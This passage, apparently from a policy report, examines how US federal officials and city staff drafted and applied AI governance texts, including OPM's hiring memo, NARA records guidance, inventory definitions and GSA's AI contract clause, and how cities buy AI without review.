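| Drafting job descriptions and announcements | The responsible official reviews, revises and adopts the draft | The official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
| Drafting qualification requirements and interview questions | Officials also validate them against the job's actual duties | Nobody performs and documents that validation before use |
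| Screening résumés and checking eligibility | An official reviews the whole application and decides on that basis | Officials ratify the output without reviewing the application |
| Recommending whom to reject, refer or select | The official records an independent conclusion that cites the application | The official's reasons merely restate the AI's |
| Scoring and ranking candidates | The official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the candidate's answers | Nobody can trace or review how the AI reached the score |
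| Checking the file before a final offer | The AI only points out administrative problems for staff to follow up | The output influences a candidate's rating, ranking or eligibility |
| Analysing completed hiring | The results describe overall patterns | The agency uses them in a decision about an individual, which needs its own assessment |

The memo's main text lists only four groups of uses as generally not high-impact. Scoring and ranking are not among them but appear in the appendix, with more conditions.

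The conditions for screening résumés are hard to reconcile with the aim of saving time. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and an official needs ten minutes to read each application, which takes 50 hours in total. AI summaries save little of that time if the official still reads everything. If the official spends one minute on each application, the review takes five hours, but it is hard to claim that independent review justified every result. OPM requires the official to consider "the entirety of the package", yet it also wants agencies to check accuracy by sampling enough of the output to support the official's reliance on it. An agency could emphasise the sampling if it is in a hurry or the full review if it is cautious.

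Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the memo was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions, though he objected that influential tools could escape the safeguards. He thought the most striking example was the evaluation of individual applicants, where AI could summarise and recommend people without being subject to the minimum risk practices. He stressed that labelling a tool high-impact does not ban its use, which OPM's memo also states.

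The two sides differ over whether safeguards should depend on the AI's influence or on the decision's justification. OPM's approach has a practical advantage, since an auditor can look for a justification in the file but cannot easily measure influence. Its weakness is that a justification doesn't show how much the AI influenced the decision. If software recommends 20 of the 300 applicants and the official writes a well-sourced reason for each, the file looks the same whether or not the official would have picked those 20 unaided. OPM kept other legal protections, including veterans' preference, accessibility and privacy rules. But an agency that follows its reading can skip the impact assessment and the independent review. It also no longer has to answer the inventory questions about them, which OMB asks only about high-impact uses.

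Anex-Ries also noticed that several agencies had used similar logic in their 2025 inventories, often treating AI as not high-impact if it did not make the decision directly. OPM may therefore have taken its interpretation from the staff who filled in those entries, although the resemblance doesn't prove it.

The Federal Records Act defines a record as information that an agency has made or received in the course of public business and has preserved, or ought to preserve, as evidence of its activities or for its informational value. The National Archives interpreted this definition term by term. It decided, for instance, that an agency has not necessarily "received" text that ChatGPT or Claude merely stores, unless someone downloads it or captures it in an agency system for official use. Whether a chatbot's answer is a record can therefore depend on what an employee does with it afterwards.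 Congress could change the result by amending the Act, and a court might read the Act differently.

### How a definition added 407 uses at NASA

NASA reported 18 AI uses for 2024 and 425 for 2025. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren attributed the increase to changes in reporting requirements and feedback from the 2024 submissions, not to a major change in strategy or actual use. She said the new list included research and development that NASA had not reported before.

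The change in OMB's wording was short. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) excluded all research and development from reporting, except projects that were already influencing decisions about individuals or had an approved agreement to move into agency operations. The 2025 guidance excluded only "basic research or applied research", and agencies had to report even that if it was meant to develop particular AI applications for their own use. Much of NASA's work would fit the new description.

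NASA's 407 extra entries affected the national figures. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses in total, nearly 70% more than the year before. FedScoop calculated that the increase would have been about 1,000 without NASA, so the extra entries made up more than a quarter of the growth. They also made science the most common category of federal AI use. The Department of Energy had reported a similar jump in 2023, which it attributed to clearer instructions on what counted as research and development, and its total fell the next year.

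OMB can reverse a reporting definition the following year, because it issues new instructions for each round. Agencies also have some control over the effect. According to NASA's *AI Inventory*, the agency asks its AI Strategic Working Group for input, so the group's members presumably judge first which projects belong. OMB named no drafter in either set of instructions. Its officials may well have known that the old wording confused agencies, and if so, another analyst in the same job would probably have tried to fix it. But that analyst might have chosen a different definition, which would have changed NASA's total.

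### Choosing a default for doubtful cases

Definitions leave some cases unclear, so drafters often tell readers what to do when they are unsure. In both years OMB told agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to report a use. NASA still reported only 18 uses for 2024, because OMB applied this instruction only to uses outside its list of exclusions. A broad exclusion can therefore affect what agencies report much more than an instruction to include unclear cases.

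M-25-21 also sets a default by listing uses presumed to be high-impact. OPM could not remove that presumption, but its memo describes common hiring uses as "generally not high-impact," which probably changes who has to justify their position in practice. Before OPM's memo, an official who wanted to exempt a résumé tool had to explain why, whereas now an official who wants to keep the safeguards may have to explain to an impatient hiring manager why OPM's view doesn't apply. The agency still makes the decision and can side with the cautious official.

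The National Archives left each agency to decide doubtful cases, though agencies could ask it for specific advice. Two agencies could therefore follow the guidance and still keep different material from the same chatbot.

### Supplying examples and templates

Busy officials may well skip straight to the examples and look for the one closest to their own case. The National Archives supplied two, both fairly easy to decide. In one, an employee asks an AI system some preliminary questions for a white paper, then changes the focus of her work and never uses or shares the answers, so the material is probably not a record. In the other, a security department captures an employee's AI activity log, uses it in an investigation and has to keep it in the case file, so the log becomes a record.

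A harder case is an employee who asks for a first draft, rewrites half of it and sends the result to a superior. The memo lists first drafts as a common use of AI but gives no worked example. Its general lists help somewhat. AI outputs are likely to be records if the agency saves them in its own system and uses them for official business, while preliminary drafts that nobody circulates may not be. The agency's records staff must still decide when a saved draft counts as used for official business. Their decisions affect a lot of text. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) cites an official's figure of more than 3.4 million users across government in May 2026 under GSA's AI deals.

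OPM also supplied a form with wording for the determination of whether a use is high-impact. An official can fill in the tool's name, describe the review steps and keep the prepared sentence concluding that the use "is not considered high-impact". The form includes a version for the opposite conclusion and a sample waiver request. OPM offered it for convenience and did not require it.

Templates reduce the effort of reaching a conclusion, but they can also make officials more careful. OPM's template requires specific facts about the workflow and commits the agency to reassess its conclusion if the tool changes or if audits show that the review isn't working. An official writing from scratch might have left out both. Officials may still copy the model answer and describe the intended review instead of the actual one, a problem the chief AI officer is best placed to notice.

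### Clearing and publishing the text

Before publication, a draft normally goes through a process called clearance, in which lawyers and other interested offices review it. The drafter loses some control because a reviewer with enough authority can insist on a change. But the reviewers are responding to the drafter's text, and the drafter usually proposes how to reconcile their comments.

OPM did not describe what changed when it consulted OMB, but some sentences in the guidance may have come from that consultation. All seven entries in the table of hiring uses include nearly the same sentence encouraging agencies to align with M-25-21, and OPM repeated that the assessments were its own views. Reviewers who want to protect their office's authority often ask for such sentences, but a careful drafter may also include them from the start, so they are weak evidence of OMB's influence.

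OPM's director, Scott Kupor, issued the memo, which does not name a drafter. The mailbox for questions belongs to OPM's Artificial Intelligence Governance and Adoption Program. Its staff may have helped write the memo, but an office can answer questions about a text it didn't write. Starr, who is too senior to be a mid-level official, wrote that "we talked with agencies", which suggests that his office or people close to it gathered the evidence. Career staff probably did much of the detailed work on the table and the template, but the public documents do not establish this.

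The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) memo is similar. It names only the agency as its author, but William Fischer, the acting Chief Records Officer, signed the notice that accompanied it. According to NARA's *Memos to Agency Records Officers (AC Memos)*, the agency sends out memos in this series as general announcements and keeps them online for reference, and they do not necessarily represent its current guidance.

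The head of an agency can withdraw published guidance, and a new administration can replace it, as OMB did when M-25-21 rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI use. Individual sentences can last longer. In 2024, OMB told agencies that they could not withhold an inventory entry to conceal inefficiency or prevent embarrassment. The 2025 instructions, issued under a president with quite different views on AI regulation, repeat that sentence almost word for word. Drafters under time pressure tend to start from the previous document, so someone who writes a sensible sentence about a matter no leader cares about may affect practice for several years.

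Readers can also simplify a text as they pass it on. In a memo, the National Archives listed reliance in decision-making, official use and circulation among the factors agencies should weigh. Will's news story reported that agencies should retain AI material if any of these applies, which is a clearer but stricter rule. An official who read only the news story might keep more than the memo requires.

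### Answering questions

After guidance is published, agencies usually ask questions that the drafters did not foresee. OPM offered to help agencies on request, and the National Archives referred agencies' records officers to the archivists they already deal with. Mid-level staff probably have the most freedom when they answer these questions, because a director is unlikely to read an email about one agency's transcription software. A superior can correct a reply, but only after finding out about it. Since agencies seldom publish this correspondence, there is little evidence of how often it changes a decision.

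NASA's case suggests that feedback matters, because Dooren mentioned it as well as the new reporting requirements. OPM also plans to cover AI when it oversees agencies that examine job applicants under authority it has delegated to them. This gives those agencies a practical reason to follow OPM's interpretation, even though the memo leaves them free to disagree.

### What agencies did with their instructions

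In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho checked whether federal bodies had followed the first US rules on government AI. They picked out each instruction to a federal body, such as "shall publish", in the AI in Government Act and two executive orders from 2019 and 2020. They then searched public sources in October and November 2022 for evidence that someone had carried it out. Where a requirement was ambiguous, they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

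Outsiders could verify fewer than 40% of 45 requirements as implemented. A more detailed count puts the share at about 27%, with another 16% not implemented and 58% impossible to confirm either way. Agencies may have met some of the unconfirmed requirements privately, so these figures may understate what they did.

The evidence is stronger for duties to publish, because a document that nobody can find has not served its purpose. The 2019 order required certain agencies to publish plans for regulating AI. Lawrence and colleagues found plans from only 5 of the 41 agencies they thought were probably covered. They had to estimate which agencies were covered because OMB's guidance did not identify them and a member of the responsible committee did not answer their inquiry. OMB had supplied a template, but using it did not guarantee a substantive plan. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every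 section, while the Department of Health and Human Services identified 11 statutes that gave it relevant powers.

The early inventories were just as uneven. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration listed 36 uses, mostly scientific research. Customs and Border Protection left out a facial recognition system described on its website. All 45 uses reported by the Department of Energy came from three offices, each of which listed one person as the contact for its entries. Lawrence and colleagues thought it plausible that these offices had assigned an employee to the task and the others had not. If so, the department's public record depended largely on whether each office had someone assigned to compile it.

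Lawrence and colleagues blamed vague mandates and a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership. Vague terms made the staff shortage worse, because lower-level offices had to work out for themselves whether a rule covered them and what counted as AI. They did not rule out other explanations, such as that agencies may have given little priority to orders from a president about to leave office. Their preferred explanation fits the Energy inventory well, but a survey of published documents cannot show why an office published nothing.

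Publication has since improved a great deal. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) examined the next set of rules using data up to October 2024. It found that 30 of 35 large agencies (86%) had published a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI. The comparison with the earlier 12% is imperfect because the two groups of agencies differ. Still, the new rule removed two of the earlier ambiguities by applying to every agency and requiring those without AI to say so. White House attention had also increased, so clearer drafting does not account for all of the improvement.

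Capacity had improved less clearly. Wang and colleagues found that 89% of the chief AI officers agencies had named also held another main job. Among agencies that requested money specifically for AI, excluding the Department of Defense, the average request for running the officer's office was $270,000, enough for only one or two experienced officials. Of 42 agencies with plans, 25 reported developing internal guidance on generative AI, but only 14 specified safeguards for it, and 9 explained how they were putting those safeguards into effect.

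The next round of plans, due at the end of September 2025, reused a good deal of text from the previous round. According to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*, the Department of Energy described its problems with data and infrastructure in almost the same words as the year before, and GSA and Veterans Affairs also reused wording. The problems may have stayed the same, but the repetition also suggests that some staff treated the plan as a form to update. FedScoop initially found about 20 plans. It found neither a plan nor the separate AI strategy for nine of the two dozen largest agencies, but the government shutdown had begun by then, so the missing documents are weak evidence of neglect.

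Some agencies' plans describe further guidance of their own. An Energy working group with members from across the department wrote a checklist for deciding whether a use is high-impact. The Department of Transportation set out how a review committee advises its chief data and AI officer and reports to its governance board, and it requires staff to record their determinations in a dedicated system. Homeland Security produced a risk framework it had promised the year before. For an employee registering a new AI tool, the agency's checklist or form may matter more day to day than OMB's memorandum, and the people who wrote that checklist or form work much closer to the systems it covers.

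## Writing contract terms and buying AI systems

A checklist binds the agency that wrote it but not its suppliers. If staff will later need a supplier's test results or a description of its training data, someone has to write that into the contract before it is signed. In M-25-22, OMB told agencies what their AI contracts should secure and left most of the wording to them. GSA then set out to write one clause, 552.239-7001, for the contracts that much of the government buys through. It published two drafts before the final text, so outsiders can follow how the wording changed.

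### A clause that arrived in a contract update

GSA posted its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on the Multiple Award Schedule web page on 6 March 2026. The schedule is a set of standing contracts from which agencies order commercial goods and services. GSA changes these contracts in bulk through periodic "refreshes", and attached the nine-page draft to Refresh 31.

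Suppliers had two weeks to comment. According to FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*, GSA seems to have announced the change only in an automated email to people who subscribe to schedule updates. Jennifer Aubel, a consultant who received the email, said that in nearly 20 years of GSA work she had never seen such a large change introduced that way. GSA later extended the deadline from 20 March to 3 April and postponed the clause until the next refresh.

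Some law firms date the first draft to January, including Holland & Knight (2026), which describes a version on GSA's Interact platform that month and an informal draft in March. GSA's own page, however, gave 6 March as the day it first shared the language with industry. The draft's heading reads "FEB 2026", so staff had probably finished a version some weeks before most suppliers saw it. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thought so too, telling FedScoop, "They clearly didn't do this overnight."

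GSA did not explain why it used a refresh, but the most likely reason is speed. Kelsey Hayes, a government contracts lawyer, told FedScoop that GSA has usually posted changes to its acquisition regulation in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, with 30 to 60 days for comment. GSA was also under pressure to act. A July 2025 presidential order had barred agencies from buying AI models with what the administration regarded as ideological bias, and in December OMB told agencies to revise their procurement policies to comply. The law firm Venable, in *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), linked the timing to the government's break with Anthropic, which had rejected a condition that appears in the draft.

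Skipping full rulemaking was less unusual at GSA than the reaction suggests, because the agency was already rewriting its whole acquisition regulation through "deviations", authorised departures from the published text that take effect before formal rulemaking. Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, set out this sequence in a memorandum dated 15 January, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026). The March draft was also labelled a "GSAR Deviation". Practitioners were surprised that such a large change came through the schedule's web page with a two-week deadline.

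### What changed between March and June

GSA published a revised draft in the Federal Register on 17 June. In the notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA said that because the issue was complex, it would gather comments before deciding between a deviation and formal rulemaking. The comment period ran until 3 August and included a public listening session on 14 July.

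Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two drafts, and the differences are large.

| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", a term GSA left undefined | Contracts under which a large language model processes government data, unless the model is part of a common commercial product or incidental to the purchase |
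| Foreign components | Only American AI systems, with no component that a non-US entity made, developed or controlled | Suppliers must "maximize" their use of models from US-incorporated companies, and may use incidental foreign components that bring no security or control risk |
| Government's licence | Use for "any lawful Government purpose" | Use for the purposes and scope of the particular contract or order |
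| Refusals | The system could not refuse work because of the supplier's discretionary policies | GSA dropped the rule |
| Supplier's own content | No express protection for content that the supplier feeds into the system | The supplier keeps ownership of this "Background Data" |
| Trade secrets | No express protection | No duty to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets |
| Ending a contract over ideological bias | The supplier pays reasonable decommissioning costs, without a limit | The supplier pays only after written notice and a failure to fix the problem, up to a limit |

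The licence drew the most attention. AI companies limit what customers may do partly through usage policies, which they can enforce with filters, and partly by training models to decline some requests. The March draft would have barred suppliers from using their policies to block an agency's lawful requests. But GSA added that it was not requiring anyone to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. The draft would therefore probably have allowed refusals trained into a model, but it might not have allowed filters added on top.

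The March draft was also more flexible than its critics implied. Its last paragraph let the agency and the supplier agree to revise the licence for a particular order, along with the terms on privacy, data export and changes of model, but not the ban on foreign components or the rules on ideological bias. A contracting officer could have agreed to drop the most controversial words in the clause from individual orders. Few suppliers would have wanted to depend on that, since the outcome would have varied with the officer.

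Two of the June changes brought the clause closer to OMB's text. In M-25-22, OMB asks agencies to maximise their use of American AI. The March version had turned that preference into a ban, and the June version restored the preference. The exemption for common commercial products also has a precedent in M-25-22. OMB's test, as quoted on the legal news site JD Supra, is based on whether a product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. The comments may have prompted both changes, but a careful reviewer could have proposed them from OMB's memorandum alone.

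The June update also added new burdens. GSA defined four roles in the supply chain: the developer of a model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that configures it and the service provider that delivers the finished product. Each role had its own companion clause, and the main contractor had to pass the right one to each company. According to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the contractor also had to obtain attestations that these companies had carried out the requirements. PilieroMazza (2026), another law firm, described the obligations as far more detailed and enforceable for the contractors still covered by the clause.

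Some of the narrower wording in the June draft would have been hard for contracting officers to apply. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) pointed out that GSA had not defined "processed by" or "incidental". Suppose an agency buys a records system that includes an AI search box. Under the draft, one officer could treat the search box as incidental because the agency is paying for storage, while another could apply the full clause because staff will type confidential questions into the box every day.

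### Where the clause stands

GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, which applies to a whole category of contracts. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency added it to Koses's deviation memorandum on 28 September. It took effect for new contracts on 19 October, though contracting officers could use it earlier. GSA planned to add it to schedule contracts on 6 November, as part of Refresh 34. Formal rulemaking, with another round of comments, is supposed to follow, but GSA had set no dates for it by early October. Until then, the clause operates as policy, and GSA can rescind it without repealing a codified rule.

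The final clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of it. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists chatbots, agentic systems and document tools among the products covered. The June draft, by contrast, would have exempted a model embedded in a word processor. GSA instead excluded contractors that use AI only on their internal systems, without giving the government access or putting government data into it.

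GSA also abandoned the four roles after one draft. Under the final clause, a contractor passes obligations on to subcontractors that handle government data. If the agency ends a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs cannot exceed 25% of the affected order's value.

The "unbiased AI principles" mostly disappeared. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the models must acknowledge uncertainty. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase kept since March. It may also suspend use of a model at any time. In June, a suspension could last only until the supplier had dealt with the performance problem.

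### Who changed the wording

A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency was "thoughtfully integrating stakeholder feedback", and several changes match what commenters had requested. The definition of "government usage context" is the clearest example. In March, GSA excluded technical data from government ownership if it contained no "government usage context", but did not explain the phrase. At the July listening session, Tillipman proposed three questions for identifying information that deserved protection: whether it exists because the government used the system, whether it reveals how the government works, and whether someone could infer this from several records together, even if no single record reveals it.

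The final definition has nearly the same parts, so a law professor appears to have supplied the test for a phrase that GSA's drafters had introduced.

Other matches are looser. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia wrote to GSA that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely follows that principle. But speakers at the July session had already argued much the same, according to the summary by Alston & Bird (2026). GSA officials there said that assigning responsibility across the supply chain was still the central difficulty. Because several commenters and the officials identified the same problem, crediting Nvidia with the solution is mostly guesswork.

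Industry clearly influenced the clause but did not dictate its terms. GSA received more than 75 written comments on the June draft, so almost any revision would have resembled someone's request, and the requests it refused are more informative. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir urged the agency to withdraw the rule completely. GSA went ahead with it. Speakers in July called the seven-day deadline for reporting a decline in a model's safety or performance unworkable, yet a seven-day deadline remains. Nvidia and more than 230 other companies had signed a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GSA relaxed its foreign-control requirements for models that also publish their code and data, but not for those that publish only their weights.

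The White House's July 2025 order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", so GSA could not simply drop the subject. Tillipman, who greeted the shorter text with "Hallelujah", acknowledged this (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room, though still some, for political use against suppliers. A drafter is unlikely to have cut back a presidential priority without asking someone senior. The mid-level officials whom Page and Jenkins interviewed in the UK routinely sought direction on points like this.

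The clause may also have changed between March and June because a different office took it over. GSA released the March draft through the schedule contracts, which the Federal Acquisition Service runs. Edwards (2026), in *GSA Seeks Comments on Draft AI Data Safeguarding Clause*, attributed the June version to the Office of Acquisition Policy, which writes GSA's procurement rules. The notice's reference number supports this because it starts with MV, the code for that office in Koses's memorandum. Specialists in regulation would probably add definitions, exemptions and a proper comment period whatever suppliers had told them. In the April version of the memorandum, Koses ordered the rest of GSA to cancel any mandatory procurement policy that had not come from the policy side of the agency. That would have made a clause from the schedule programme awkward to defend, though the memorandum does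 not mention the AI clause.

The public record suggests that outside commenters deserve a fair amount of credit and that the president firmly constrained the drafting, but it shows very little about individual staff. Analysts in the Office of Acquisition Policy probably sorted the comments, proposed the new definitions and sent the politically sensitive points to their superiors. If so, their judgement mattered most on questions that no leader was likely to raise, such as what counts as government usage context. But another competent team, facing the same objections and the same order, would probably also have narrowed the licence and dropped the outright ban on foreign components. In its August comments on the June draft, the PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence and the approach to foreign ownership, among other revisions. These changes had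 the most pressure behind them, so they are weak evidence of anyone's personal influence.

Internal drafts could settle some of this. The public will find even the final changes hard to trace, because GSA said it did not expect to post line-by-line comparisons of its revised regulations. Instead, in the April memorandum, Koses encouraged readers to use AI tools to compare the old and new texts.

### What the contracting officer still decides

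A clause has no effect on a purchase until a contracting officer puts it in the contract. Under the March draft, officers "must insert the clause" in contracts for AI capabilities. They still had to recognise that a purchase included AI, which is easy for a chatbot but harder for a case management system whose brochure lists AI as one feature among many.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the government, raised the opposite worry in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It warned that officers might insert the clause as a precaution where it did not belong, and asked GSA to make them document their reasons. The concern is plausible because an officer who leaves out the clause may have to explain a data leak, while the supplier bears most of the burden of an unnecessary clause. Adam Starr described a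 similar incentive among cautious hiring staff at federal agencies.

GSA's final clause is "self-deleting", which reduces the harm from excessive caution. If the product turns out not to use a language model in the relevant way, the clause no longer applies, even though it remains in the contract. But somebody must decide whether the clause applies, and the supplier will usually know first. An officer who inserts it in every contract and never asks about it again may leave that decision to the supplier, which has the most to gain from it.

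Officers have even more freedom with existing contracts, because GSA lets them decide whether to add the new terms. Suppose an agency signed a two-year contract for an AI writing assistant in August 2026. If the officer does nothing, the old terms may govern the agency's data until August 2028. If the officer proposes a change, the supplier can ask for something in return, such as a higher price or a longer commitment. An officer with sixty other contracts to manage has an obvious reason not to propose one.

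The drafts also took some discretion away from these officers. According to PilieroMazza, GSA's June draft let the contracting officer set the percentage limit on decommissioning costs. The final clause sets it at 25% for everyone, which gives suppliers certainty but prevents officers from adjusting the limit to the risk of a particular system. Officers can still apply the clause to a contractor's internal AI tools, which could matter a good deal when a consultant uses a model to analyse an agency's files.

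Koses's memorandum recommends that GSA procurement staff who are unsure what to do upload the new text to GSAi, the agency's chatbot, and ask it their question before emailing the policy division. This could produce quick and fairly uniform answers, but the policy staff may never hear about some of the confusion their wording causes.

It is still unclear how much the terms of an AI contract depend on the individual officer. Research on other purchases has found that some officers get better prices than others, but there is no comparable measure of how well they negotiate AI terms. A fair test would compare officers who bought the same AI product in the same year and check whose contracts included testing rights and limits on data use.

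### How cities buy AI without reviewing it

Few cities have anything like GSA's clause. The best evidence on how cities buy AI comes from *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 19 employees involved in buying AI across seven US cities. Johnson and colleagues found that purchasing rules written long before today's AI products largely determine which systems a city examines and who decides on them.

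In a full competitive purchase, a department describes what it needs, the city invites proposals, staff score them and lawyers negotiate the contract. At each step, someone can ask how the system works. To avoid running a competition for small items such as toner, cities use a simpler process for purchases below a certain cost. This threshold is sensible for protecting the budget, but it protects the public poorly because cheap software can affect many people.

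Suppose a city requires a full review for purchases above $50,000 a year, and a supplier offers the housing department a tool for prioritising inspections at $4,000 a month. The annual cost is $48,000, so the department can buy the tool without that review. If five departments make similar purchases, the city spends $240,000 a year on AI that nobody outside those departments has examined. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, although a supplier that knows the threshold can easily set its price just below it.

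Johnson and colleagues also found that cities could acquire AI without the standard competition. A department may be able to order from a contract negotiated by another government, which may have asked different questions about AI or none. It may accept a free pilot, which stays below any spending threshold because it costs nothing. Or a supplier may add an AI feature to software the city already uses, and the procurement office may have no reason to look at the feature because it sees no new purchase.

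These routes also affect who decides. The department that wants a tool usually knows the work best and often pays for the tool, so it has a strong claim to choose. Procurement staff can insist on a fair process, and IT or privacy staff can object, but they may learn of a small purchase only after the department has started using the product. A privacy officer with formal authority over AI reviews has little practical power over a system that never reaches review. In a city where small purchases can skip review, an employee who adds two questions about AI to the form for every software request, whatever the price, may have more influence than the official who writes the AI policy.

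Even when city staff review a purchase, they often lack the bargaining power to act on what they find. A large supplier sells the same product to many customers and has little reason to rewrite its terms for one city. The supplier also knows much more about the product than the buyers do, and it can decline to describe the training data by saying it is confidential. The city's only alternatives may be a competitor with similar terms or going without the product, and the department has often already promised to have it by a set date.

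GSA buys on behalf of much of the federal government, yet companies still warned that they might sell to agencies outside its contracts if the terms were too burdensome. GSA gave way on several of those terms. A city of 200,000 people has far less bargaining power with suppliers.

The interviews with 19 people in seven cities explain how AI gets past review, but the sample is too small to show how often this happens. Employees who agree to discuss AI procurement may work in cities that take the subject more seriously than most. If so, purchases elsewhere probably receive less scrutiny.

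### A shared form and what suppliers wrote on it

Cities can partly make up for weak bargaining power by asking suppliers for the same things. In November 2023, digital privacy staff in San José, California, started the GovAI Coalition with about 50 agencies. It gave governments a place to share policies and documents for managing and buying AI, and later grew to more than 600 organisations. One of its templates is the AI FactSheet, a standard form on which a supplier describes its product, including its training data and performance.

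This is one of the few cases where the public record links a widely used AI governance document to staff below the top of an organisation. Those staff had no authority over other cities, but the FactSheet saved others work because a small city that adopted it did not need its own AI specialist to decide what to ask. Tillipman predicted a similar effect for GSA's clause when she told FedScoop that people tend to follow a template once they see one exists.

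Many cities faced the same problem after generative AI became popular, so another city or a national association might well have produced a similar form without San José. The San José staff probably made shared documents available sooner and persuaded more governments to use the same ones. That counts as leverage, but the coalition's growth from 50 members to 600 doesn't measure it, since later members may have joined because it was already large.

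Coalition membership is also weak evidence about purchases, because an organisation can join without ever using the FactSheet. The FactSheet can change a purchase only if a member sends it to the supplier, the supplier answers it properly, and an official reads the answers and is willing to change the terms or abandon the purchase.

Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) assessed 39 FactSheets completed by suppliers. They gave 22 (56%) the lowest score for information about training data. In 21 (54%), the supplier reported no performance results. A buyer with one of these forms would know what the product is for but might not know whether it works.

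At least four of the 39 FactSheets must have had both problems, because 22 and 21 add up to 43. Anywhere from 22 to all 39 could have had at least one. These figures would not include suppliers that refused to complete the form, so disclosure across the whole market may be worse.

The results suggest that a good form does not ensure good information, but the form can still be useful. A blank answer can be valuable if the buyer treats it as a reason to stop. Without the FactSheet, the buyer might not have noticed that the performance results were missing. But staff who lack the power to change a supplier's contract may also lack the power to insist on a complete answer. A shared form lets them ask suppliers the same question, and they would gain more bargaining power if many cities also agreed not to buy until they got an answer.

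Timing also matters, because suppliers have a reason to cooperate while they are still competing. A city can ask for a FactSheet at that stage. The documentation duties in GSA's March draft were legally binding and extended to the information an agency needs for its impact assessment, but they applied on request after the government had signed the contract. A careful buyer would ask for the results before choosing a supplier and then make the answers part of the contract.

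Evidence that FactSheets affect purchases would include contracts that changed after a city read a FactSheet, proposals that lost because their FactSheets were poor, and suppliers that improved their answers after several cities complained. Kuehnert and colleagues' scores measure the quality of disclosure, which comes before any of these outcomes.

### Signs that a purchase escaped review

Auditors, journalists and newly appointed privacy officers can often spot an unreviewed system from ordinary purchasing records. None of these signs proves that anyone did something wrong, but each justifies a question to the department that uses the system:

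- The price is just below a review threshold, or several departments have placed small orders for the same product.
- The department ordered from another government's contract, and the file contains no questions of its own about AI.
- A free pilot has no end date, or staff already rely on its output for real cases.
- The supplier added the AI feature after the contract began, and nobody amended the terms.
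- The contract consists only of the supplier's standard terms, with no right to test the system or obtain information for an impact assessment.
- The supplier left the training data or performance section of a FactSheet blank, and the file contains no follow-up.
- A GSA contract for an AI product lacks the new clause, and the officer recorded no reason for leaving it out.

The last sign needs careful interpretation because contracts signed before 19 October 2026 may lawfully lack the clause. A missing reason in an older file may mean only that the officer has not yet recorded one.

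The quickest check is to compare the software an organisation pays for with the systems it has reviewed. This will miss free pilots and features added in an update, since neither produces a new invoice. To find those, someone has to ask the IT staff which products send data to an AI model, then ask the people who use them what they do with the results.

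## Deciding which AI systems count as high-impact

Once an agency knows it has an AI system, someone has to decide whether the system is high-impact and therefore needs the seven minimum practices. Agencies published these decisions for thousands of uses in the 2025 inventory, so outsiders can compare classifications across agencies, which they can rarely do with drafts or contract negotiations.

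### From description to label

Deciding whether an AI system is high-impact starts with a description of the problem it should solve, its expected benefits and its outputs. The people closest to the system usually seem to supply this description. In an email to colleagues about OMB's new requirements, Charles Worthington, the chief AI officer at the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025), called these people "use case owners" and promised to keep holding weekly office hours to help them. Under the 2024 rules, the Department of Justice had its components report their own uses, and planned to search purchasing, privacy and IT records for any they had missed.

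How an official describes a system can determine early on whether it is treated as high-impact. OMB lets agencies report the transcription of a virtual interview in bulk, as an everyday use, but it presumes translation to be high-impact when it is for an interaction that directly informs an agency decision. Software that both transcribes and translates immigration interviews could fit either description. OMB requires a separate entry for anything high-impact, but an official who thinks of the software as a transcription tool may never ask whether it is high-impact.

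An official then compares the use with OMB's list of fifteen kinds of AI use presumed to be high-impact. Energy staff have a checklist from their working group for this step. Veterans Affairs had gone further under the 2024 rules. According to Nextgov/FCW's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025), the department wrote an internal document that classified a representative set of its possible AI uses and explained each classification. An official with a new tool could look for the nearest example instead of starting from the definition.

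If the use seems to be on the list, the official applies the principal-basis test. OMB tells agencies to consider the AI's specific output. It adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in a listed area without being a principal basis for the decision, and an official can cite that footnote in the written notice that rebuts the presumption. A use that nobody matched to the list requires no notice or published reasons, so deciding that the list does not describe a system is the least visible way to keep it out of the category.

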